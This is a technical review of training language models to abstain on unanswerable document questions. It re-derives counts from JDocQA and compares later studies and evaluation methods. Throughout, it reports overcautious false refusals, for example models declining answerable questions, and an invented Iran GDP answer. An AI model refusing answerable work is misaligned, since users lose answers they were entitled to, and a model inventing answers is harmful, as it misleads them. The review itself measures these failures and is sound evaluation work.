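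The paper's main table lists 1,788 unanswerable questions and 1,000 that need several pages, but one passage of the text swaps the two numbers. The table is probably right. The published averages imply that about 340 of the 2,310 validation and test questions, or 15%, are unanswerable. Across the whole dataset, 1,788 questions would also be 15%, while 1,000 would be 9%.

### Average scores

Onami and colleagues trained one version of each model on all 9,290 training questions and another on the same set without the unanswerable ones, which probably numbered about 1,450. They did not replace the questions they removed, so both versions trained on the same answerable questions, and the first also trained on the unanswerable ones.

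They then tested both versions on 1,176 questions, and again on only the answerable ones. Yes/no, factoid and numerical answers had to match the reference exactly, apart from trivial differences such as punctuation. Open-ended answers received a BLEU score, which measures how many word sequences they share with the reference. In the table, "with" and "without" refer to the unanswerable training items.

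| Model | All questions, with | All questions, without | Answerable only, with | Answerable only, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rinna GPT-2 336M | 19.41 | 17.81 | 19.61 | 20.12 |
| rinna GPT 1B | 20.46 | 17.59 | 20.18 | 20.02 |
| rinna bilingual 4B | 23.02 | 23.01 | 21.17 | 25.95 |
| OpenCALM 7B | 18.33 | 16.95 | 17.53 | 17.97 |
| weblab 10B | 16.94 | 17.96 | 16.20 | 19.06 |
| PLaMo 13B | 20.33 | 21.11 | 18.35 | 24.29 |
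| StableLM Base 7B | 29.71 | 25.68 | 28.33 | 29.21 |
| StableLM Instruct 7B | 29.56 | 26.25 | 28.66 | 29.75 |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.01 | 28.25 | 25.70 | 30.57 |

On all questions, six of the nine models scored higher when fine-tuned with unanswerable items, one by only 0.01, and three scored lower. On answerable questions alone, eight of the nine scored lower when fine-tuned with these items, by up to 5.9 points.

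The paper's text lists OpenCALM, weblab and Llama 2 as the models that did not benefit. But according to its table, OpenCALM gained 1.4 points, and the three that did not benefit were weblab, Llama 2 and PLaMo.

Onami and colleagues conclude that the unanswerable items help curb hallucination. The averages alone can't show this, because they mix exact-match scores with BLEU scores and answerable questions with unanswerable ones. A model could raise its average by finding more answers, without abstaining more often.

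### Counts recovered from the percentages

The exact-match scores allow a better comparison. Each is a whole number of right answers divided by the number of questions, so we can work out both numbers. All the published test percentages fit 169 yes/no, 215 factoid and 171 numerical questions, of which 146, 198 and 152 respectively are answerable. That leaves 59 unanswerable questions.

For example, StableLM Instruct, fine-tuned with unanswerable questions, scored 72.78% on all the yes/no questions (123 of 169) and 76.02% on the answerable ones (111 of 146). It therefore responded correctly to 12 of the 23 unanswerable yes/no questions. The counts below come from the same calculation and do not appear in the paper.

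| Model | Unanswerable right, with (of 59) | Unanswerable right, without (of 59) | Answerable right, with (of 496) | Answerable right, without (of 496) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rinna GPT-2 336M | 14 | 0 | 115 | 125 |
| rinna GPT 1B | 13 | 0 | 115 | 109 |
| rinna bilingual 4B | 27 | 0 | 116 | 151 |
| OpenCALM 7B | 16 | 0 | 100 | 98 |
| weblab 10B | 15 | 0 | 102 | 116 |
| PLaMo 13B | 27 | 0 | 99 | 147 |
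| StableLM Base 7B | 29 | 0 | 162 | 172 |
| StableLM Instruct 7B | 29 | 0 | 165 | 180 |
| Llama 2 7B | 25 | 0 | 148 | 179 |

Adding unanswerable questions to the fine-tuning data raised every model's correct abstentions from zero to at least 13. Across the nine models, it added 195 correct abstentions and lost 155 right answers. Llama 2 gained 25 correct abstentions but lost 31 right answers, which partly explains its lower average. The rest of the drop came from its open-ended answers, whose BLEU score fell from 24.68 to 23.29.

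The same method doesn't work for open-ended questions, which make up just over half of the test, because BLEU gives partial credit and a score doesn't correspond to a number of right answers. Onami and colleagues had a person rate 100 open-ended answers from each of four models, but all four had trained with the unanswerable items, so the ratings can't be used to compare training with and without them.

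### Why every model scored zero without the items

A model that was never trained to abstain is likely to answer everything, as the earlier fine-tuning experiments showed. But the scoring also makes a zero almost certain, because a model got credit only for producing one particular phrase, and that phrase was never a training target for the versions fine-tuned without unanswerable questions.

The results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 suggest that this matters. Onami and colleagues tested both without fine-tuning, using hand-adjusted prompts, and the same calculation gives each of them 0 out of 59. GPT-4 probably declined sometimes in its own words and got no credit, rather than making up an answer every time.

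So the zeros don't mean that the unsupported-answer rate was 100%. Likewise, StableLM Instruct's 29 correct abstentions mean its rate on these questions was at most 51%, since some of the other 30 responses may have been refusals in different words.

The paper gives one clear example of the failure. One question was what affected Iran's GDP and consumer prices in 2016, which the document doesn't explain. StableLM Instruct trained without unanswerable questions answered that GDP had grown by 18% and inflation had fallen, then described the effect of American sanctions in 2018 and 2019. The version trained with unanswerable questions answered that the text didn't mention it.

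### The right answers that were lost

Yes/no questions account for 131 of the 155 lost answers. Llama 2 lost 30 answers on yes/no questions, one on numerical questions and none on factoid questions.

Yes/no questions are also the easiest to get right by guessing. Onami and colleagues note that a model that always answered "yes" would score 61.57% on them, counting the unanswerable ones. That figure matches 117 of the 190 yes/no questions in the validation set, or 74% of the 159 answerable ones. PLaMo, when trained without unanswerable questions, got 75% of the answerable yes/no test questions right, about what it would score by always answering "yes". Much of the drop in its score when trained with them may therefore come from guesses it stopped making. Llama 2 had scored 86% without them, so it probably lost some correct answers that were not guesses.

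Training with unanswerable questions also caused genuine false refusals. One question was about the details of a car that a city had seized for unpaid taxes and was auctioning. StableLM Instruct, trained with the unanswerable questions, replied that the text didn't mention it. The text did contain the details, since StableLM Base, which also received only text, correctly gave the make, the year and the mileage of 124,344 km.

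#### Better judgement or more refusals

StableLM Instruct learned something about which questions to refuse. Its right answers fell from 180 to 165, whereas refusing about half of all questions at random would have reduced them to about 92. The evidence is weaker for PLaMo, which had 99 right answers, compared with about 80 if it had refused questions at random at its own refusal rate.

The false refusal rate can also be roughly estimated. Onami and colleagues report that OpenCALM and weblab predicted "not mentioned" for 11.9% and 13.7% of questions, and the other models for around 20% or more. They don't specify whether these figures are for the test set. If they are, and StableLM Instruct abstained on 20% of questions, it wrongly refused about 16% of the answerable ones, assuming it abstained on unanswerable open-ended questions as often as on other unanswerable questions. Its *d′* would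 then be about 1.0, which indicates a limited ability to tell answerable from unanswerable questions.

### How the mix of questions changes the result

About 17% of the validation questions are unanswerable, compared with 12% of the test questions. On the validation set, eight of the nine models had a higher average when fine-tuned with unanswerable questions, and weblab had a lower one. The averages for PLaMo and Llama 2, which fell on the test set, both rose on the validation set, although Llama 2's rose by only 0.14.

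The counts show how much the mix matters. Suppose a right answer and a correct abstention are worth one point each, and everything else is worth nothing. If *L* is the share of answerable questions that a model stops getting right and *G* is the share of unanswerable questions that it starts getting right, the items raise its score when the share of unanswerable questions is above:

***L* / (*L* + *G*)**

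For the short questions in the test, this threshold is 6% for StableLM Instruct, 13% for Llama 2 and 17% for PLaMo. The actual share was 11%, so StableLM Instruct gained overall and the other two didn't. Someone who thinks a wrong answer is worse than no answer would probably accept the items at a lower share. The paper doesn't separate wrong answers from false refusals, so the thresholds for that case can't be calculated.

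### Questions about figures the models could not see

Annotators wrote questions about tables, charts and maps as well as text, but the nine models received only text that software had extracted from the PDF or read from an image of the page. In the tanker example, the software misread several characters. Models received only the beginning of any text that exceeded their input limit, which was 1,024 tokens for eight of the nine. The average text is about 1,000 characters, so some inputs probably lost the part with the answer.

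This causes problems in both training and testing. The "answerable" part of JDocQA's training data probably includes targets that the model's input doesn't support. Both versions of each model trained on these examples, so the comparison is fair, but the examples may have weakened what the models learned from the unanswerable items. In testing, a model that correctly says "not mentioned" when the answer was in a missing chart loses a point. Some of the 155 lost answers may be correct abstentions of this kind, or guesses that happened to be right. To find out, someone would have to check each answer against the exact text the model received.

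Onami and colleagues also tested three forms of a model that takes images, one with a blank image, one with the whole page, and one with only the region containing the answer. The first two showed the same pattern as the text models. With the whole page, including unanswerable questions in fine-tuning raised correct abstentions from 0 to 36 of the 59 and lowered right answers from 175 to 147.

The results for the cropped images don't make sense. They imply that a model trained without unanswerable questions produced the exact refusal phrase for 32 of the 59 it was tested on. Every other model trained that way scored 0, so the most likely explanation is a mislabelled row. The design is also flawed because an unanswerable question has no answer region to crop, and the missing region could reveal the label.

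### One phrase and one training run

The models learned a single refusal phrase and were tested with prompts in the same style as their training prompts, so they may have learned a habit tied to that format. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found a severe case of this. Only half of its training prompts included an instruction to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions, but when the researchers removed the instruction from all the test prompts, accuracy on those questions fell to zero. The JDocQA paper mentions no such instruction, and its models still abstained, but nobody tested them with different wording or another kind of document.

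Onami and colleagues report one result for each version of each model. Repeating the fine-tuning with a different random order of examples could change the counts, so OpenCALM's gain of two right answers and rinna 1B's gain of six are weak evidence of improvement. Even without that variation, 29 correct abstentions out of 59 gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 62%. The evidence that correct abstentions rose from zero is much stronger, because this happened in all nine models.

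### Later experiments with a similar design

Nobody appears to have directly repeated the JDocQA comparison on newer models. The closest experiment is in an appendix to *Sufficient Context*, where Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 3 7B Instruct on questions with retrieved passages, using three versions of the training data. In the first, every target was the known answer. In the second, they changed a random 20% of the targets (400) to "I don't know". In the third, they changed the same number, but chose them from questions whose passages were insufficient to answer them.

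Both changed versions made the model abstain more than the original did. One advantage over JDocQA's design is that changing the targets keeps the number of training examples the same. But it also removes 400 answers from the training data, whereas JDocQA's models kept all of theirs.

Training on unanswerable questions may not always reduce the number of right answers. *SAGE-QA* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama models on SQuAD 2.0 improved results on both answerable and unanswerable questions. The 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions got almost the same number of answers right, but the larger one correctly abstained on 327 more questions. However, the comparison is with models that lacked this fine-tuning, so practice with SQuAD's short answers could account for the gain on answerable questions. A version trained only on answerable questions might have done even better on them.

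Thakur and colleagues found a much larger loss when they tested models trained with Trust-Align, a method that teaches abstention whenever the retrieved documents don't state the answer. On the Minecraft questions, this training raised a 3-billion-parameter model's correct abstention from 36% to 89%, but the model then attempted only 44% of the answerable questions. Part of that loss arises because the Minecraft test follows the both-sources rule, which differs from the rule Trust-Align teaches.

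JDocQA's unanswerable questions keep their documents, and a later experiment suggests that this matters. In *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to predict, from a language model's internal activations, whether a passage answers a question. They did not retrain any language model. One set of classifiers learned from unanswerable questions with their original passages, and the other from the same questions with the passages deleted.

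On SQuAD 2.0, a classifier for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ranked a random answerable question above a random unanswerable one 94.7% of the time when trained with the passages, compared with 92.3% without them. For Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 93.4% and 90.4%. The researchers then used the classifiers to decide which of the models' answers to keep. The classifiers trained with passages gave F1 scores 4.0 and 1.9 points higher, but they also let through more answers to unanswerable questions, because the researchers set the cut-off to maximise F1.

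## Choosing unanswerable training examples and checking what the model learned

Adding unanswerable questions to the training data makes a model abstain more often. Whether it also makes the model more useful depends on how many questions the developer adds, which passages come with them, when they appear in training and what response they teach.

### How many to add

In *FinRAG-12B*, Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B to answer bank customers' questions from retrieved passages. More than 40 financial institutions use the model. To decide how many refusal examples to include in training, they tried ratios from 10% to 30% in steps of two percentage points and chose 22%. Above 26%, the model refused too many questions that its passages did answer. They published no scores for the individual ratios, so it isn't clear how much better 22% was than, say, 16%.

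It also matters what the 22% is a percentage of. The training set has 17,795 refusal examples.

| Compared with | Refusal examples (%) |
|---|---|
| All 98,648 training examples | 18 |
| The other 80,853 examples | 22 |
| The 38,294 examples in the second stage of training | 46 |

The paper describes the refusal examples as 22% of the training mixture, but its counts work out to 22 refusals for every 100 other examples. A developer who made refusals 22% of the whole set would have 28 for every 100 other examples. If the tested ratios were calculated the same way as the final one, a ratio of 28 to 100 is past the point where performance fell.

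*Omni-Persona* (Lee et al., 2026) reports results for both ends of a wider range of training mixes. Instead of documents, its test gives a model four personal profiles, each with a photograph, a voice recording and a short text, and asks about one person. In about half of the 750 questions, that person isn't among the four, and the model should abstain. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni-3B by reinforcement learning with different shares of these absent-person questions.

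| Absent-person questions in training | Answerable questions right (%) | Absent-person questions declined (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.0 | 39.6 |
| None | 43.0 | 0.6 |
| About half | 24.3 | 63.0 |

Making half of the training examples unanswerable, rather than none, raised correct abstentions on unanswerable questions by 62.4 percentage points and lowered right answers on answerable ones by 18.7. If a correct abstention and a right answer count equally and errors carry no penalty, the half-and-half mix is better only when more than 18.7 / (18.7 + 62.4), or 23%, of users' questions are unanswerable. The share in the test was 48%, which favours that mix. Penalising wrong answers would lower the threshold.

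Oh and colleagues recommend 0.6 unanswerable examples for every answerable one, which makes 37.5% of the examples unanswerable. Yet their main model, trained at that ratio, declined only 26.7% of the absent-person questions, fewer than before training. It also declined fewer answerable questions (15% instead of 25%). The discrimination measure *d′* was 0.41 before training and 0.40 after, so the model answered more often but got no better at distinguishing absent-person questions from answerable ones.

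Abstain-R1 also compares training with and without unanswerable questions. Without them, Liang and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model got 67.5% of answerable questions right and declined 4.4% of unanswerable ones. With about 30% unanswerable questions in reinforcement learning, the figures were 57.2% and 68.1%. The same calculation gives a threshold of 14%.

These studies don't establish a single best share of unanswerable training examples. Shi and colleagues found that 10% was enough for three of the four models they trained with reinforcement learning, while about 16% of the JDocQA training questions were unanswerable. The results depend on the starting model, the training method and how hard the questions are. A developer can start with a range of 10% to 30% but has to test several values within it, and should record what each percentage refers to.

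### Passages that almost answer the question

The easiest way to make an unanswerable example is to pair a question with a random passage. For example, a question about hut prices on Mount Fuji might be paired with a page about tax forms. A model can get this right by detecting that the passage is on another subject, without checking whether it contains the price. This method won't work on a leaflet that mentions huts but gives a different price.

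Katerenchuk and colleagues avoided this by taking customers' questions from real banking conversations and pairing them with retrieved passages that were on the right subject but lacked the answer. They also made the answerable examples written from company filings harder by placing the passage with the answer at a random position among three to seven others on similar topics. Both kinds of example therefore include related passages that don't help, and the model can't use the subject alone to decide whether to refuse.

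Oh and colleagues took a similar precaution with their test questions about faces and voices. Each of the four profiles gives a different value for the detail the question asks about, such as a person's job. A model therefore can't find the right profile by looking for the only one that mentions a job, and when the right person is missing, there are four plausible wrong answers.

This reasoning is the main support for using related passages. Nobody appears to have fine-tuned two copies of a model, one with related passages and one with random ones, and compared them on the same documents. The closest evidence is the classifier experiment by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, in which training with the original passages worked better than training with them deleted. Some random passages are probably still worth including, since a failed search can return them, but they shouldn't be the only kind.

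The instruction in the prompt has to fit the unanswerable training examples. FinRAG-12B is trained and used with the same prompt, which tells it to reply "I don't know" if none of the passages are *relevant*. But in the refusal examples, the passages are relevant and only the answer is missing, so a model that followed the instruction literally would answer them. An instruction to abstain when the passages don't contain the answer would be clearer.

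### Confirming that the answer is missing

If an "unanswerable" training example does have an answer in its passage, it teaches a false refusal. Katerenchuk and colleagues don't describe how they checked for this. Thakur and colleagues give a detailed procedure for their Minecraft test, which would also work for training data:

1. One model writes a question about a fact from a page that the searchable collection doesn't include.
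2. A program searches the collection for that *fact* and retrieves ten passages. A second model rejects the question if any of them states or implies the fact.
3. The program searches again, this time for the *question*. The second model rejects it if the passages answer it.
4. A person reads the questions that are left.

Searching for the fact as well as the question can find old pages that state the fact in another context, which a search for the question alone would miss. In a trial with three question-writing models, the checker rejected 17% to 20% of the draft unanswerable questions because the collection already stated the fact. Without that check, those questions would have been wrongly labeled unanswerable.

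Thakur and colleagues chose Gemma 4 31B as the checker because it was stricter than another model they tried. In early trials, Gemma rejected 11 of 213 draft *answerable* questions as unsupported, while the other model rejected none of 144. The team also rejected any question whose verdict was unreadable, which discards a few good questions but keeps doubtful ones out.

Whoever writes an unanswerable test question has to show that the answer is missing from the whole collection. In a training example, the answer only has to be missing from the exact text the model receives, so a person or a strong model can check by reading a few passages.

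The wording of the questions can also reveal the label. Words such as "new", "recently" or the name of a month would suggest an addition to the game, so Thakur and colleagues first listed them as forbidden in the instructions to the question-writing model. This made the model's wording stiffer and easier to classify, so they removed the list and instead discarded questions containing those words after they were written.

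To measure what was left, they trained a simple classifier on the questions' wording, excluding the names of game items. It ranked a random unanswerable question above a random answerable one 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With the item names included, it did so 80% of the time. A model trained on such questions could learn to refuse whenever it sees an unfamiliar name. Using each question twice, once with a passage that answers it and once with a passage that doesn't, removes this shortcut.

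### Changing examples that are already in the training set

A developer may not need to add many new examples if the existing data already contains the ones that matter. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, looked for individual training examples that affect whether a model abstains. They used *influence functions*, which estimate how a behaviour would change if one example counted slightly more in training:

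influence = −∇*f* ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*

Here ∇*L* is the gradient of the example's loss, so −∇*L* is the direction in which the example pushes the model's weights. *H* describes how sharply the total training loss curves in each direction, and multiplying by its inverse reduces the example's effect in directions where changing the weights would sharply raise the loss on other examples. The behaviour *f* is the average log-probability the model assigns to abstaining on 300 questions it can't answer, and ∇*f* is the direction in which *f* rises fastest. A positive result means giving the example more weight should make the model abstain more.

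One example with a positive score was a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, with a refusal as the target response. An example with a negative score was a question about whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", with a confident comparison as the target response.

Luo and colleagues then used these scores to select 2.5% of the training examples and retrained four models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Replacing their target responses with abstentions made all four models abstain more on unanswerable questions, while replacing them with answers made the models abstain less. Both effects were larger than those from rewriting randomly chosen examples.

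The questions came without documents, so the result may not carry over to answering questions from a supplied document. The main measure was the share of *unanswerable* questions the model declined, so it doesn't show how often the model refused answerable ones. However, the researchers report that the changes stayed mostly within the intended behaviour.

If it does carry over, correcting a bad example is more useful than deleting it. Suppose a training set pairs the Mount Fuji leaflet with the question "How high is Mount Fuji?" and the target "3,776 m". Under a document-only rule, the developer could keep the question and change the target to "The leaflet does not give the height." This removes an example of the failure and adds a realistic unanswerable question. The new target must be true, though, and rewriting influential examples without reading their documents would turn some good answers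 into false refusals.

### All at once or in stages

Katerenchuk and colleagues trained FinRAG-12B in two stages. The first used 60,354 questions and answers from outside the company, with quotations from the passages or references to them. The second used 38,294 examples closer to real customer questions, including all the refusals. They used a test of 258 banking questions to compare this two-stage training with training on either group alone and on both mixed together.

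They published the percentage of questions each version refused and the percentage of those refusals that were correct. The counts in this table are calculated from those percentages.

| Training data | Questions refused | Correct refusals | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| External data only | 1 (0.4%) | 0 | 1 |
| Internal data only | 45 (17.4%) | 24 | 21 |
| Everything mixed | 120 (46.5%) | 47 | 73 |
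| Two stages | 34 (13.2%) | 19 | 15 |

The two-stage model had the highest share of refusals that were correct, 56%, and Katerenchuk and colleagues conclude that staging resolves the conflict between answering and refusing. The paper doesn't report how many of the 258 questions are unanswerable, but there must be at least 47, because the mixed model correctly refused that many. The two-stage model correctly refused only 19, so it answered at least 28 unanswerable questions, an unsupported-answer rate of at least 60%.

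The paper's F1 score doesn't reflect these answers because it covers only answerable questions. The version trained on external data refused just one question in the whole test and had the highest F1 of the four, 0.972.

At least 47 of the questions were unanswerable, so a perfect model would refuse at least 18% of all questions. GPT-4.1 refused 20.2%, which Katerenchuk and colleagues describe as excessive, and FinRAG-12B refused 12.0%, which they describe as well judged. FinRAG-12B refused only 31 questions, so even if every refusal was correct, it answered at least 16 that it should have declined. GPT-4.1 probably did refuse some answerable questions, since its F1 was lower (0.900 against 0.936), but its overall refusal rate isn't evidence of that.

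FinRAG-12B resolved 84.5% of queries at a large US credit union, compared with 77.4% for the product it replaced. The increase benefits the bank, but a query may also count as resolved when the customer receives a plausible invented answer.

The staging experiment shows that the share of refusals in the data doesn't determine how often a model refuses. The model trained on the mixed data, where 18% of examples were refusals, refused 46.5% of the test questions, while the one trained on the internal data, where about 46% were refusals, refused 17.4%. The mixed model's answers were also much worse, with an average quality score of 3.28 out of 10 against 5.91 for the two-stage version, so something more general may have gone wrong in its training. The two stages also used different learning rates, so it's hard to attribute the difference to the order alone.

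Reinforcement learning has no abstentions to reward if the model starts out never abstaining, so Liang and colleagues first fine-tuned their model on 4,600 worked examples that included abstentions.

Stopping training too early can also produce a model that refuses without having improved its answers. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* tracked a 7-billion-parameter model on trivia questions during training. The model's wrong answers fell steeply in the first 40 steps, while its right answers barely increased. Accuracy rose clearly only after the share of wrong answers had levelled off. A developer who watches only the number of wrong answers might stop when the model has learned to refuse but has barely improved its accuracy.

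### What the model should say

The simplest target response to an unanswerable question is a fixed refusal such as "I don't know", which is easy to train and score. In grounded question answering, this refusal can be untrue, because a model may be able to give the height of Mount Fuji from its training data even when the supplied leaflet omits it. "The leaflet does not give the height" is accurate in either case. This wording also avoids implying that the missing information doesn't exist, as "There is no hut price" does.

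A more informative target response states what is missing, as in "The leaflet says that huts need booking but gives no price for a night." Liang and colleagues trained Abstain-R1 to give such responses and tested versions with parts of the method removed. In the table, "demonstrations" means the worked examples used for supervised fine-tuning.

| Version | Answerable: right (%) | Answerable: refused (%) | Unanswerable: refused (%) | Unanswerable: refused and named the gap (%) |
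|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| Demonstrations only | 55.4 | 17.3 | 51.9 | 37.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 53.3 | 12.5 | 65.1 | 8.5 |
| Both, with no reward for naming the gap | 55.9 | 17.2 | 64.5 | 50.2 |
| Both, with that reward | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |
| Both, with no penalty for false refusals | 46.1 | 36.2 | 82.4 | 63.8 |

The demonstrations mattered most for explaining refusals. Without them, the model refused 65.1% of the unanswerable questions but named the missing information in only 8.5%. The reward for naming it added about five points, so a developer without a second model to judge the explanations would lose little by relying on demonstrations.

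A refusal is also easier to check when it names the missing information. If a model declines to answer the hut question because "the leaflet does not give the opening dates", its reason is wrong, and a tester who counted only refusals would miss the error.

Without a penalty for false refusals (last row of the table), the model refused far more of both kinds of question and lost 11 points of accuracy. Its *d′* was 1.28, almost the same as the full version's 1.30. The penalty therefore changed how readily the model refused but had almost no effect on how well it told the two kinds of question apart.

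*Preference pairs* are a third kind of target. Each training example has a preferred response and a rejected one, and training makes the first more probable relative to the second. For the hut question, the preferred response could be "The leaflet gives no price for a hut" and the rejected one "4,000 yen". The pair directly teaches the model that the plausible figure is wrong, whereas an ordinary example only shows the right response.

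Preference pairs can also teach a model to answer when the document contains the answer. For the gate fee, the preferred response would be "4,000 yen" and the rejected one "The leaflet does not say." A training set without such pairs always ranks abstaining above answering. Trust-Align, one of the methods that Thakur and colleagues tested, uses preference training.

### Refusing only when told to

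A model may learn to abstain only when the prompt tells it to. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero when the prompt left out this instruction, even though half of the training prompts had left it out too.

One possible explanation is that the model almost never abstained without the instruction, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reward on those prompts. If so, demonstrations of abstention without the instruction should help, though the researchers didn't try this. The unanswerable training questions were also mathematics problems, which may have made the habit of abstaining narrower than one learned from documents. The models trained on JDocQA did abstain without such an instruction.

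The researchers recommend putting the instruction in the system prompt, which the developer controls. This is sensible for a single product but works less well for a model that other people will build on, because they may leave the instruction out of their own prompts.

A change of prompt can also produce what looks like an effect of training. On the Minecraft questions, Abstain-R1 abstained on 87.7% of the unanswerable ones, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the model it was trained from, abstained on 35.7%. But Abstain-R1 used its own prompt template. When Thakur and colleagues gave the original model the same template, it abstained on 75.7%, so the template accounts for 40 of the 52 percentage points between the two models.

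A single unanswerable example in the prompt can have a similar effect. Liang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct five worked examples, one of them unanswerable. On their own test, its refusals of unanswerable questions rose from 9.4% to 59.2%, and its false refusals rose from 18.8% to 23.2%. Fine-tuning should have to beat this result, since adding examples to a prompt takes almost no effort.

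### Whether training improved the model's judgement

The Minecraft results for Trust-Align show why a higher abstention rate isn't enough. The table compares each trained model with the model it started from, after one search. The *d′* values are calculated from the published rates, with every answerable question that a model didn't attempt counted as a false refusal.

| Model | Unanswerable: abstained (%) | Answerable: attempted (%) | *d′* |
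|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 35.7 | about 98 | 1.6 |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3 | 43.6 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 57.0 | about 96 | 1.9 |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7 | 42.7 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with Abstain-R1's template | 75.7 | 75.9 | 1.4 |
| Abstain-R1 | 87.7 | 73.1 | 1.8 |

Trust-Align made both models abstain on about nine in ten unanswerable questions, but they also refused more than half of the answerable ones. Measured by *d′*, they became worse at telling the two apart. The size of the drop is uncertain because the exact values depend on assuming normal curves and on a small number of refusals by the original models, but there is certainly no sign of improvement.

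Trust-Align 3B declined 395 of the 700 answerable questions in the Minecraft test. This is partly because Trust-Align teaches models to answer only from the supplied documents, a rule the test doesn't follow. The search missed the source passage for 63 of the 700 questions (9%), and a model following that rule may have been right to decline those. But Trust-Align 3B also declined at least 332 of the 637 questions whose source passage it had received.

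Thakur and colleagues checked whether the questions that Trust-Align 3B refused were ones that the original model would have got wrong. The original model scored 43.2% on the 395 refused questions and 49.1% on all 700, so it must have scored about 57% on the rest. Trust-Align 3B therefore tended to refuse harder questions, but it also refused many that the original model got right. Overall accuracy fell from 49.1% to 22.7%.

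Abstain-R1 did better. Compared with the original model under the same template, it abstained on 12 points more of the unanswerable questions and attempted only 3 points fewer of the answerable ones. It therefore distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions modestly better, but Abstain-R1 wasn't clearly better than the original model with the ordinary prompt. Its training included no retrieved documents, so the test differed from what it was trained on.

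Testing on familiar material can overstate what a model has learned. The main test that Liang and colleagues used draws mostly on the same collections as their training demonstrations, and there the model's refusals of unanswerable questions rose from 9.4% to 68.1%. The model improved far less on Abstain-QA, which was not used in training. Its refusals of unanswerable questions rose from 30.0% to 40.1%, while its false refusals rose from 15.3% to 16.8%.

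### A before-and-after test

These failures suggest a test that a developer can run before and after fine-tuning.

The first step is to decide whether the model may use its own knowledge, and to write down the highest acceptable false refusal rate before seeing any results. For a leaflet service, that limit might be 10%. Without a limit set in advance, it is easy to excuse a large rise in refusals because the unsupported-answer rate is low.

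**2. The questions come in pairs.** They use documents that the training data doesn't include. Each question appears once with a text that answers it and once with a related text that doesn't, such as leaflets with and without a hut price. A search of each text covers the fact as well as the question, and a person reads the result. A smaller set from a different field helps show whether the model has learned more than the style of its training documents.

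**3. Testing the original model with good prompts.** Fine-tuning has to improve on the best result the original model gets from three prompts: the ordinary prompt, one that clearly tells it to abstain when the text lacks the answer, and one with one or two worked examples.

**4. Train a comparison copy.** Fine-tune one copy with the unanswerable examples and another without them, with everything else the same. Repeat each run with the examples in a different random order, because a single run can be unusually good or bad.

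**5. Changing the prompt.** This check runs the trained copies with the instruction they saw in training, with a reworded version, and with no instruction. If they stop abstaining when there is no instruction, every product that uses the model will need to include it.

**6. Separate counts for each outcome.** Evaluations should count right answers, wrong answers, abstentions and premise denials separately, for both answerable and unanswerable questions, because a combined score can hide large changes. In the study by Oh and colleagues, reinforcement learning lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's correct abstentions by 12.9 points and its false refusals by 9.8 points. The combined accuracy fell by only 2.6 points, which could have been due to chance.

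**7. The developer compares answers to the same questions before and after training.** McNemar's test, which Oh and colleagues used, counts only the questions where the outcome changed. If 40 unanswerable questions went from an answer to an abstention and 10 went the other way, the test calculates how often 50 fair coin flips would split at least that unevenly. This happens about once in 40,000 tries, so the change is almost certainly real. The developer then runs the same test on the answerable questions.

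**8. Separate judgement from caution.** Suppose training has one of these two results:

| | Unanswerable: abstained (%) | Answerable: refused (%) | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 5 | 1.39 |
| After training, first result | 80 | 15 | 1.88 |
| After training, second result | 80 | 30 | 1.37 |

The unsupported-answer rate falls from 60% to 20% in both cases, but only in the first has the model become better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. In the second it has just become more cautious, and a stricter prompt might have done the same.

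With 300 questions of each kind, the 95% interval for the first improvement in *d′* runs from about 0.1 to 0.9. With 100 of each, the interval would include zero, so the test would be too small to show that *d′* had improved.

**9. Reading the new refusals.** Evaluators should check how often the original model was right on the answerable questions that the trained model now refuses. If it was right about as often on these as on the other answerable questions, the new refusals aren't concentrated on its mistakes. Evaluators should also check whether each text contains the answer, because some apparent false refusals will be errors in the test.

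**10. Checking longer answers for lost detail.** A model can avoid unsupported statements by saying less. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, training raised one model's share of fully supported responses on FACTS Grounding from 35.0% to 82.3%, while the average number of claims per response fell from 14.2 to 6.2. Some of the missing claims were presumably made up, but others may have been details the reader needed. Counting the *supported* claims in each response before and after training shows how much useful information the model has stopped giving.
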